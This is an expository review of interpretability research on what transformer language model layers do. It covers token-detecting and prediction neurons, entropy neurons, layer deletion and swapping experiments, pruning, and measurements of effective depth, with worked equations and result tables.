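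Early activations also predict whether the model will recover a word. For Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter fitted a single direction in the residual stream after layer 2 to separate successful splits from failed ones. The probability that this direction ranked a random success above a random failure was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences, where chance is 0.5. Across the twelve models, this probability ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. They left out the middle 60% of splits, which made the task easier.

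A larger limitation is that every word tested is also a single token in the model's vocabulary. Rare words and names have no single-token version to compare with, so the experiments don't show how models assemble them.

### Languages and topics in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that respond to the kind of text a token appears in. One neuron in the seventh of Pythia 1B's 16 layers responds to the word "return" only in Go code, although many other programming languages use the same keyword. Others respond to French text or to patent documents. These neurons were most common in the middle layers and each appeared to have a single meaning, though the researchers stress that nobody can rule out rare exceptions. The French neuron, for instance, also responds to French names in other languages.

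The removal test and the activation test gave consistent results for these neurons. Setting the French neuron to zero made predictions worse on French text but hardly changed them on other text. Removing one neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model probably has other ways of representing French.

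Grammar neurons only partly follow this layout. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, researchers found neurons for plurals, negation and verb forms at many depths, not concentrated in any part of the network.

### Calculating a neuron's effect on the vocabulary

Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 and 2022 that MLPs work as key-value memories. On this view, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights are a value that favours certain next tokens. The output test shows which tokens those are. If $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, the neuron's direct effect on the logits, per unit of activation, is approximately

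$$\ell = W_U\, w^{\text{out}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and the residual stream has three dimensions. Each entry of $\ell$ is the dot product of a token's row and the neuron's output vector. The table gives the results for three invented neurons.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | $w^{\text{out}} = (1, 0, 0)$ | $w^{\text{out}} = (-1, 0, 0)$ | $w^{\text{out}} = (0, 1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
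| " 1970" | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| " dog" | (0, 1.2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| " the" | (0, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "ing" | (0, −0.9, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| "ed" | (0, −1.1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

The neuron with output vector (1, 0, 0) is a prediction neuron, which raises the scores of a small set of tokens and leaves the others unchanged. Reversing the vector gives a suppression neuron, which lowers the scores of the same set. The neuron in the last column is a partition neuron. It raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest, so it affects whether the model starts a new word.

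Nobody can inspect these lists by hand for every neuron, but two statistics summarise their shape. If $\mu$ is the mean of the $V$ entries of $\ell$ and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{\ell_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{\ell_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens account for most of the variation, and the sign of the skew shows whether the neuron raises or lowers them. In the example, the prediction neuron has a skew of 1.5 and a kurtosis of 3.25. The suppression neuron has the same kurtosis but a skew of −1.5, and the partition neuron has a kurtosis of only about 1.2. The contrast is much larger with a real vocabulary. A neuron that raised 350 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by equal amounts and changed nothing else would have a kurtosis of about 140.

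### Prediction neurons, then suppression neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, calculated these statistics for every neuron in five GPT-2 medium models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern was very similar in all five models, and largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

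This is good evidence of a change with depth because it applies the same test to every layer, although a low kurtosis in an early layer doesn't show what the neuron does indirectly. The layers also differ in how many of their neurons favour particular next words, and some early neurons, such as OPT's "weather" neuron, already do.

One set of neurons in GPT-2 medium lowers the scores of years between 1700 and 2050, yet these neurons are active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and reduce a probability that earlier neurons have pushed too high. On this account, the late layers contain many imperfect detectors for the same set of tokens, some raising their scores and some lowering them, and the combined estimate is more reliable than any single one.

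Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found a related pattern without using the vocabulary. They compared the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes in 12 newer models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In the early and middle layers, the typical neuron added more of what it had detected, while in later layers it tended to remove some of it. This result describes the median neuron in a layer, so it can hold even though most of the early token detectors in OPT, a special group in an older family of models, suppress the tokens they detect.

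Gurnee and colleagues compare late neurons of this kind to motor neurons, which make muscles move, because they are better described by their effect on the output than by any feature they represent. Early neurons that detect tokens would correspond to sensory neurons. Researchers at Anthropic later used the same two terms for bands of layers in Claude. The comparison is useful, but a single neuron can play both roles. The "weather" neuron, for example, both detects a word and changes the scores of words that may follow it.

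The depth pattern also narrows the claim about key-value memories. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that late MLPs in particular build predictions, by suppressing concepts as well as promoting them. Voita and colleagues object that position neurons don't fit the account, because their "key" isn't a pattern in the text and their "value" doesn't seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

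One late neuron in GPT-2 medium had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. Training had penalised large weights, so a neuron this size should have had some use. When Gurnee and colleagues artificially increased its activation, the model became less confident, but its ranking of the tokens stayed mostly the same. They called it an entropy neuron, after entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.

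The explanation involves normalisation, which the calculation above leaves out. Just before the unembedding, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If a neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores, this rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream.

In the five-token example, the third entry in every row of $W_U$ is zero, so nothing written in that direction changes a logit directly. Suppose the stream is (4, 3, 0) and, for simplicity, normalisation divides it by its length, 5. The probability of " 1970" is then 65% and that of " dog" is 15%. If an entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 12), the stream becomes (4, 3, 12), whose length is 13, so every logit shrinks to 5/13 of its previous value. The probability of " 1970" falls to 36% and that of " dog" rises to 20%, but the ranking of all five tokens stays the same.

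*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that real networks work this way. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on the unembedding's output, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. The researchers replaced the activation of each of six entropy neurons with its average and measured how much the model's predictions changed. When they repeated this with the normalisation scale held fixed, much of the effect disappeared. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

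They also showed one situation in which GPT-2 small uses such a neuron. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, the model can copy the second half from the first and becomes very confident. One entropy neuron in the last layer becomes more active during the repetition. Holding its activation at the average from before the repetition cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model's confidence down. This raises the loss slightly when the copied token is right but reduces it when the token is wrong.

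The neuron depends on earlier layers to detect the repetition. In the middle of the network, Stolfo and colleagues disabled three induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. The neuron's activation then fell almost to its level when the text first appeared.

An early neuron couldn't play this role in the same way, because later layers would process its output before the final normalisation. This is a difference in kind, but Stolfo and colleagues examined only the last layer, so their results can't show exactly where such neurons begin. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the second-to-last layer that has the opposite effect, making the model more confident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that mostly the same entropy neurons are present before and after the extra training that turns a text predictor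 into an assistant, so they don't seem to explain how that training changes a model's confidence.

### Most neurons don't recur

All of these examples involve a small minority of neurons. To see how many neurons recur across seeds, Gurnee and colleagues compared activations in the five GPT-2 medium models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each other model, then subtracted the highest correlation they got after randomly mixing that other model's neurons. The difference, averaged across the other models, was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%). In GPT-2 small, the share was 4.2%.

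The share of neurons that count as recurring depends heavily on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure on five GPT-2 small models and counted 5.7% of neurons as recurring at a threshold of 0.5, 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Setting the recurring neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. They also report that zeroing all the other neurons, about 94% of the model's total, made little difference, which is hard to believe as stated.

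The recurring neurons follow the expected order. In GPT-2 medium, neurons that respond to a single token are mainly in the first two layers, and those that respond to the previous token are most common in layers 4 to 6, counting from 0. Almost all the recurring neurons in the later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. However, the recurring neurons are only 1.3% of neurons and could easily be unrepresentative, which would be a strong objection if there were no other evidence.

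Two of the results don't have this problem. The curves for prediction and suppression neurons include all the neurons in each model, and they nearly coincide across models even though few individual neurons recur. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a neuron's best match in another model, however poor, tended to be at a similar depth. Models trained from different seeds therefore seem to divide work between early and late layers in a similar way.

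Polysemantic neurons make it hard to describe neurons one by one, but they are less of a problem for a claim about how function changes with depth. The early neuron that responds to "prime factors" also responds to many things on unrelated topics, but most of those that researchers have identified are the same kind of input, short strings of tokens.

### Token detectors divided among layers

Voita and colleagues also found that each layer of the largest OPT model has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover more than 10,000. Each layer mostly detects tokens that no earlier layer has covered. The detector for "title" is in layer 1, the one for "weather" in layer 5 and the one for "school" in layer 10. The researchers describe the layers as an ensemble, with the work divided among them, rather than a sequence in which each layer builds on the last.

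That description seems right for these neurons. The model doesn't need to check for "title" before it can detect "weather", and the two detectors don't differ qualitatively. They may be at different depths mostly because of where there was room. The early and late parts of a network can therefore differ in kind even if neighbouring layers don't.

Sharing of this kind doesn't explain everything in the early layers. When Busigin and Pinter split words into five fragments, the middle three passed information about the first fragment to the last. Each did so within a window of two or three layers, which came about one layer later for each position further along the word. The order matters here because a fragment can't pass on information that hasn't reached it yet.

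## Deleting and swapping layers in language models

OPT's token detectors suggest that neighbouring layers sometimes share one job, but those neurons account for a small part of what each layer does. In a cruder experiment on whole layers, researchers delete a layer from a trained model, or swap two neighbouring layers, and measure how much the predictions change. In the basic version they don't retrain the model, so the other layers can't adapt.

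### What each intervention can show

Let $f_l(h)$ be everything that layer $l$ adds to the residual stream $h$, through its attention heads and its MLP together. After layers 1 and 2, the stream is normally

$$h + f_1(h) + f_2\big(h + f_1(h)\big)$$

Deleting layer 1 leaves $h + f_2(h)$. Swapping the two layers gives $h + f_2(h) + f_1(h + f_2(h))$.

If each layer could only process the output of the layer just before it, deleting a layer or swapping two would ruin the model's output. If layers were interchangeable, swapping two of them, or replacing one with a copy of the other, would change nothing.

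In an intermediate case, two layers detect different things and neither uses the other's results, as with OPT's detectors for "title" and "weather". Swapping them is harmless because the stream ends up close to $h + f_1(h) + f_2(h)$ in either order, but copying one layer over the other would lose a detector. A harmless swap therefore shows that the order of the layers matters little, not that they do the same thing.

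Researchers usually measure the change in the predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p_t$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $t$, and $q_t$ the probability after the change, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each, a shift to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02, and a shift to 90% and 10% gives 0.51.

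### Residual networks as collections of short paths

Researchers first tried deleting layers in image classifiers. In a residual network, as in a transformer, each block adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from a trained 54-block residual network. Most deletions made no noticeable difference. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no such additions, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance.

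Veit and colleagues explained the contrast by counting paths. Information can go through each residual block or bypass it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths from input to output, whereas VGG has only one. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves $2^{44}$ paths, less than a thousandth of the original number, yet the network still classified about 80% of images correctly. The error rose smoothly as they deleted or shuffled more blocks. They found that paths through more than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing to the signal that adjusts the weights during training. They concluded that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of separate and fairly shallow networks whose outputs add up.

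The paths share blocks, however, and each block applies a nonlinear function to the sum of everything that reaches it, so the output does not split exactly into one contribution per path. One would also expect a smooth decline from a long series of small corrections to a single estimate.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated the deletion test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer made the predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

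### Sixteen language models

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024, later revised) is the broadest study of this kind. It covers 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Microsoft's Phi. The models have 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. The researchers deleted and swapped layers at every depth in the GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the effects using a million tokens of varied text.

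The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token when a layer was deleted or swapped. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that a layer can still contribute from a slightly different position.

Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. It converts raw token vectors into the form that all later layers were trained on, so deleting it gives those layers input unlike any they have processed. The model then spreads its probability over many tokens rather than concentrating it on one.

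Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, although GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. The unembedding acts directly on the last layer's output, so no later layer can correct an error there.

### Four stages with fuzzy boundaries

Based on these exceptions and the robustness of the middle layers, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models process text in four stages. They used a different measurement as evidence for each stage.

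**Detokenization** comes first. In early layers, attention heads focus mostly on the few tokens just before the current one, and this bias weakens with depth. The researchers also tested Pythia 2.8B on sequences ending in a four-token word. In one early head, the word's last token attended most strongly to its first, a pattern absent from sequences without such a word. Attention patterns alone don't show that the model uses the information, but Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments support the same account.

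The next stage is **feature engineering**, in which the model determines what words mean in context. The evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations, in this case to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. In the middle layers the logit lens still shows very uncertain predictions, so the model may represent a word's meaning before it determines the next token. Some of that uncertainty may come from the lens, which can be inaccurate at those layers.

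**Prediction ensembling** starts around the model's midpoint. The logit lens shows the predictions becoming more certain, and prediction neurons become common, peaking at about 85% of the model's depth. To test whether such neurons work as a group, the researchers trained probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons to tell whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single ones, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. The gain from combining neurons is better evidence for an ensemble than the win over the model, since the probes were trained only for this one task.

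**Residual sharpening** takes up roughly the last tenth of the network, where suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and MLPs make their largest additions to the residual stream. Running each layer in a block of five twice made the predictions more certain if the block came from the later half of the model. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also raised some benchmark scores.

Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. They say that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. Combining four measurements is also a problem, because four quantities that rise and fall gradually at different depths would suggest a sequence of stages even in a network with no clear divisions. The results support a gradual change of function better than they support exactly four stages.

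A less prominent comparison, made in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, bears more directly on whether neighbouring layers do the same work. The researchers compared each MLP's output after a swap with its normal output. In the feature-engineering stage, an MLP moved one place earlier produced output closer to that of the layer it replaced than to its own normal output. In the later half, an MLP's output stayed much the same after a swap and was nearly unrelated to its neighbours' output. Swaps do little harm in either region, but only the earlier one looks like repeated refinement. The later MLPs seem to be specialised, though their order happens not to matter much.

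### Why the middle can be more abstract than the end

The peak in the word-meaning probes is part of a wider pattern. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's activations as a general summary of a text and tested these summaries on 32 tasks, such as grouping similar documents. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

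The last layer didn't produce the best summaries, which suggests that abstraction doesn't increase steadily with depth. The last layers probably discard information that doesn't help predict the next token. For example, the fact that a document is a patent is of little use in predicting that the next word is "the".

In four of the five vision transformers that Skean and colleagues tested, classification accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. In the fifth, AIM, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. AIM learns to predict the next patch of an image from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts tokens. The researchers concluded that this kind of training, called autoregressive, causes the mid-depth peak.

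That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. BERT and AIM both predict small pieces of the input. But two of the vision transformers that improved to the end, BEiT and MAE, also learn by reconstructing missing patches, so the cause remains unclear.

### Moving a layer and copying one

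Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged larger groups of layers, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They compared the layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes or none. In separate experiments they:

- skipped a block of middle layers;
- ran the block in reverse or random order;
- gave every layer in the block the same input and averaged the results;
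- replaced every layer in the block with a copy of the centre layer.

Running the middle layers in random order did less damage than running them in reverse, and both did less damage than skipping them. Replacing them with copies of the centre layer was by far the worst, and performance soon fell to the level of random guessing. If the middle layers had all computed the same function, the copies would have changed nothing, so the layers can't be identical. They might still do similar work, since small differences in what each layer adds could matter when one layer's addition is repeated many times.

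When the middle layers run in parallel, none of them can use another's output. Most scores fell gradually, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, collapsed. Performance improved when Sun and colleagues averaged the layers' outputs and fed the result back through the same layers two more times. They had predicted this improvement by comparing layers to painters sharing a canvas, where one who paints wheels may add nothing until another has painted a car body. At least some middle layers therefore appear to depend on the output of others.

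Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared copying layers with swapping them. In GPT-2 medium, copying a layer over its neighbour gave a KL divergence below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, and 2.60 for the remaining pair, the first two layers. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the average for neighbouring pairs was 1.13, a large change in the predictions. Swapping never did more damage than copying in any model Garcia tested.

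The gap between the two tests grew as Pythia models trained, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it. Training seems to make neighbouring layers poor substitutes for each other while leaving their order relatively flexible.

Even the GPT-2 result is ambiguous. If the model hardly relies on a layer, almost any mild replacement will work, including a layer with a different function. Successfully replacing a layer with a copy of another is good evidence that the two layers have the same function only when deleting the layer does clearly more damage than replacing it.

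### Removing up to half the layers

Engineers have a practical reason to delete layers, because a shorter model is cheaper to run. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input. For a block of $n$ layers starting at layer $l$, they calculated

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h^{(l)}\cdot h^{(l+n)}}{\|h^{(l)}\|\,\|h^{(l+n)}\|}\right)$$

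at the last token, averaged over many texts. The distance is 0 if the direction hasn't changed and 0.5 if the two vectors are at right angles. They removed the block with the smallest distance and then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training. The smallest distances were usually in the deeper half of the network, though never at the very last layer.

They tested the shortened models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each. Accuracy stayed fairly level as they removed more layers, then fell suddenly to the 25% expected from guessing:

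| Models | Share of layers removed before the collapse |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 could lose about 40 of its 80 layers and still answer most of the questions it had answered before. But its ability to predict ordinary text declined steadily from the first deletion, as did its scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues suggested that early layers store much of the knowledge and deeper ones do more complex computation, such as mathematical reasoning.

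A small angle also doesn't prove that a block does little, because the residual stream carries many features at once. A block could, for example, correct the answer to a sum while leaving nearly everything else in the stream unchanged.

### Abilities that multiple-choice tests miss

How important a layer seems can depend on how researchers score the model's answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and later layers also lowered scores substantially.

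The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. Llama-3.1-8B could still look up a value in a list almost perfectly after losing any single layer beyond the first few. On the math problems in GSM8K, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B could lower its accuracy by 50 percentage points or more.

These results partly conflict with the earlier ones. Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy held up after heavy pruning even when the model wrote out its reasoning, perhaps because their model was almost nine times as large. In their tests, HellaSwag scores fell with any amount of pruning, whereas Song and colleagues saw almost no change on HellaSwag when they removed middle or late layers. It is therefore too simple to say that early layers handle knowledge and late layers handle reasoning.

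A model with layers removed may do poorly on written answers because it starts repeating itself and never reaches an answer that it could otherwise have given. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one layer from a reasoning model, s1.1-7B, and on one problem it wrote "17 divides 83521-17" over and over. With about 10% of its layers removed, Qwen3-8B scored close to zero on 30 problems from a mathematics competition, while its MMLU score had fallen only gradually.

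Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the two explanations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so rambling could not affect the result. Removing single layers near the middle still cut accuracy substantially. Removing layer 23 from a Qwen model led to many more unmatched brackets in computer code. Most single-layer deletions barely worsened summaries of news articles, so testing only summarisation would have made the same layers seem redundant.

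The damage also depends on which layers are removed. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) compared four ways of choosing them. The best one estimates how much each layer contributes to the training loss. Removing a fifth of the layers this way lowered an ordinary instruction-following model's performance by about 7% or less on tasks that involve writing text. The results were quite different for a reasoning model, and the paper concluded that this kind of pruning was a poor fit for it.

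Even a test that exercises a layer can understate its role if later components make up for the loss, as experiments on GPT-2 small show. Training a pruned model further gives some idea of how easily the remaining layers could take over the deleted layers' work. Shrestha and colleagues trained pruned models on GSM8K problems, using solutions the original models had written. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. The researchers don't claim full recovery is impossible, and much longer training might achieve it. But if the deleted layers had only duplicated work done elsewhere, the models should have had far less to relearn.

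## Whether the later half of Llama 3.1 70B computes anything new

Deleting a layer shows whether a model's performance depends on it, but not what the layer does. A late layer may combine the results of earlier layers into something that none of them contained, as InceptionV1's car neuron does with windows and wheels, or it may adjust a prediction that earlier layers have already formed. Removing either kind of layer would harm performance, but only the first kind adds to the model's effective depth, which is the number of layers whose results later layers build on. Effective depth may be much smaller than the total number of layers.

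Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this difference in the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. They mainly used math problems, because deleting layers does the most damage there, and most of their results come from only ten randomly chosen GSM8K problems. They concluded that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction of the current token, though some of their measurements support this much better than others.

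### What each layer adds to the stream

Csordás and colleagues first compared the length of the vector each layer adds with the length of the residual stream it adds to:

$$\frac{\|a^{(l)}+m^{(l)}\|}{\|h^{(l)}\|}$$

This ratio stayed fairly steady in the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. It fell most steeply for attention.

The ratio of the length of each layer's output to the length of the residual stream is likely to decline somewhat even if all layers are equally useful, because the stream gets longer as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the stream's length after $l$ layers would be about $\sqrt{l}$, and the ratio would fall from about 0.22 at layer 20 to 0.13 at layer 60. This gradual decline doesn't explain a sudden drop in the middle of the network.

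They also calculated the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and the stream itself. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value suggests that it erases something, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens what is already there. The values were positive for a short stretch at the start, but the other layers in the first half tended to erase. Near the middle the sign changed abruptly, and layers in the second half mostly strengthened what was already in the stream.

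Csordás and colleagues point out that the cosine can miss new features if a layer writes them while also strengthening or erasing old ones, so a positive cosine in the second half doesn't rule out new features there. The positive cosine can also be reconciled with Gerstner and Schütze's finding that the typical late neuron removes some of what it detects. The direction one neuron detects is a small part of the stream, so a layer can remove a few specific things while strengthening the stream as a whole.

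### Skipping one layer to see which others change

Interventions give more direct evidence. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt and recorded the stream at every layer. Then they ran it again with layer $s$ skipped. If a bar marks the second run, the relative change in what a later layer $l$ adds is

$$\frac{\big\|(h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)})-(\bar h^{(l+1)}-\bar h^{(l)})\big\|}{\big\|h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\big\|}$$

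The score is 0 if layer $l$ adds the same vector as before, and 1 if it now adds nothing. They took the highest score over all token positions and prompts, since a model may need a deep computation at only a few tokens.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed the later layers much less, but affected the output probabilities about as strongly. The late layers therefore matter for the prediction, but they seem to contribute largely independently of one another.

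A second version of the test skipped the layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half now had hardly any effect, apart from a few layers near the top. If layer 60, for example, had computed a subtotal that the model needed later in its answer, skipping that layer should have changed the processing of later tokens. This is the paper's best evidence that late layers don't compute reusable results.

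The test somewhat favours early layers. A later token can get what a layer writes at an earlier position only through attention in a higher layer, and layer 20 has 60 layers above it while layer 75 has only five. A layer that adds a relatively short vector also changes the input of later layers less, so the drop in influence from skipping layers and the drop in size in the first measurement shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

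The logit lens shows the turning point at about the same depth. From around the middle of the network, its predictions quickly approach the model's final predictions, as measured by KL divergence and overlap in the top five tokens.

Csordás and colleagues also looked for layers that directly use the output of one specific earlier layer. They subtracted that output from the later layer's input, without letting the change spread further. When they measured effects on later tokens, a few pairs of layers stood out, some far apart. Mechanisms such as induction heads, which need at least two layers, would produce this pattern, so the network clearly contains some composition.

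### Harder problems and a deeper model

If layers worked through a problem step by step, problems with more steps should depend more on late layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. In a four-layer model with effects of 3, 3, 1 and 1, the score is 2.0; it would be 2.5 if all the effects were equal. The experiment used 20 random examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain several facts together. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of steps.

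They also took a single sum in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and replaced the residual stream at one token, in one layer at a time, with an uninformative average. Every token in the sum mattered until about the middle of the network, and the numbers needed for later steps didn't matter in deeper layers than the others. This test shows when information has left a token's position, but the model could still combine the numbers at the final position in later layers.

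Csordás and colleagues say they can't explain how the models solve these problems if they don't use more depth for harder ones. Some of the 20 examples could also involve composition that the average doesn't show. Yavuz used patching experiments to find intermediate names in small Qwen models, and researchers at Anthropic traced a two-step answer to a single prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The lack of a trend may come from how the models were trained. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic alone, later steps of a calculation did use later layers, especially when the models weren't also trained to predict the questions. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same material changed little. They judged this from a handful of examples, so the evidence is only suggestive.

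Finally, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the larger one. They infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

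They tested only this one pair of models, and say the result needs to be checked on others. A good prediction also doesn't rule out new computation, because the small part of the stream that the map misses could contain whatever the larger model computes in addition. The result is better evidence that the stream's content changes with relative depth in a similar way in both models. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar for the best-matching neurons of different GPT-2 models.

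The second half also had little effect on later tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 family. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. Csordás and colleagues warn that their findings might not hold for other types of model, though the conference version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* adds the OLMo 2 family. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied a similar skipping test to protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences, and also found that late layers had weak effects.

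Extra layers do seem to be useful. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open models and found that deeper ones scored higher on a set of benchmarks, even after controlling for width.

### Three ways to count effective layers

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned these measurements into numbers that they could compare across models. They defined the end of the effective part of the network in three ways:

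- the layer where the average cosine turns from negative to positive;
- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum;
- the layer where more than 30% of the top five tokens match the final ones.

They applied these definitions to Qwen 2.5 models and to versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. The table shows how far through the network each point comes on GSM8K problems, with the original model first in each cell and the reasoning version second.

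| Parameters | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 61%, 61% | 82%, 7% | 86%, 86% |
| 7 billion | 43%, 61% | 86%, 89% | 89%, 93% |
| 14 billion | 65%, 65% | 85%, 83% | 96%, 94% |
| 32 billion | 73%, 67% | 91%, 88% | 94%, 92% |

Reasoning training didn't consistently move these points later. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do better by writing more, rather than by computing more deeply for each token. This is plausible, because every token a model writes gives it another pass through all its layers.

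They also found little difference between HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. But in all three versions of the 14-billion-parameter model, the cosine turned positive three or four layers later on AIME than on HellaSwag.

The results vary more between the three definitions than between the models. In the original 14-billion-parameter model, the effective part of the network ends at 65%, 85% or 96% of its depth, depending on the definition. Hu and colleagues call the measures based on the logit lens somewhat unstable, and the 7% in the table is obviously a failed measurement. These numbers don't show that any particular share of a model's layers is wasted.

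### Family stories with two to ten steps

A competition problem differs from an easy one in many ways besides the number of steps. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues used a more controlled task in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). In one story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to say how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The stories chain between two and ten such relations. The answer is always a single token, whereas Csordás and Hu averaged their results over many tokens, which could have hidden an effect.

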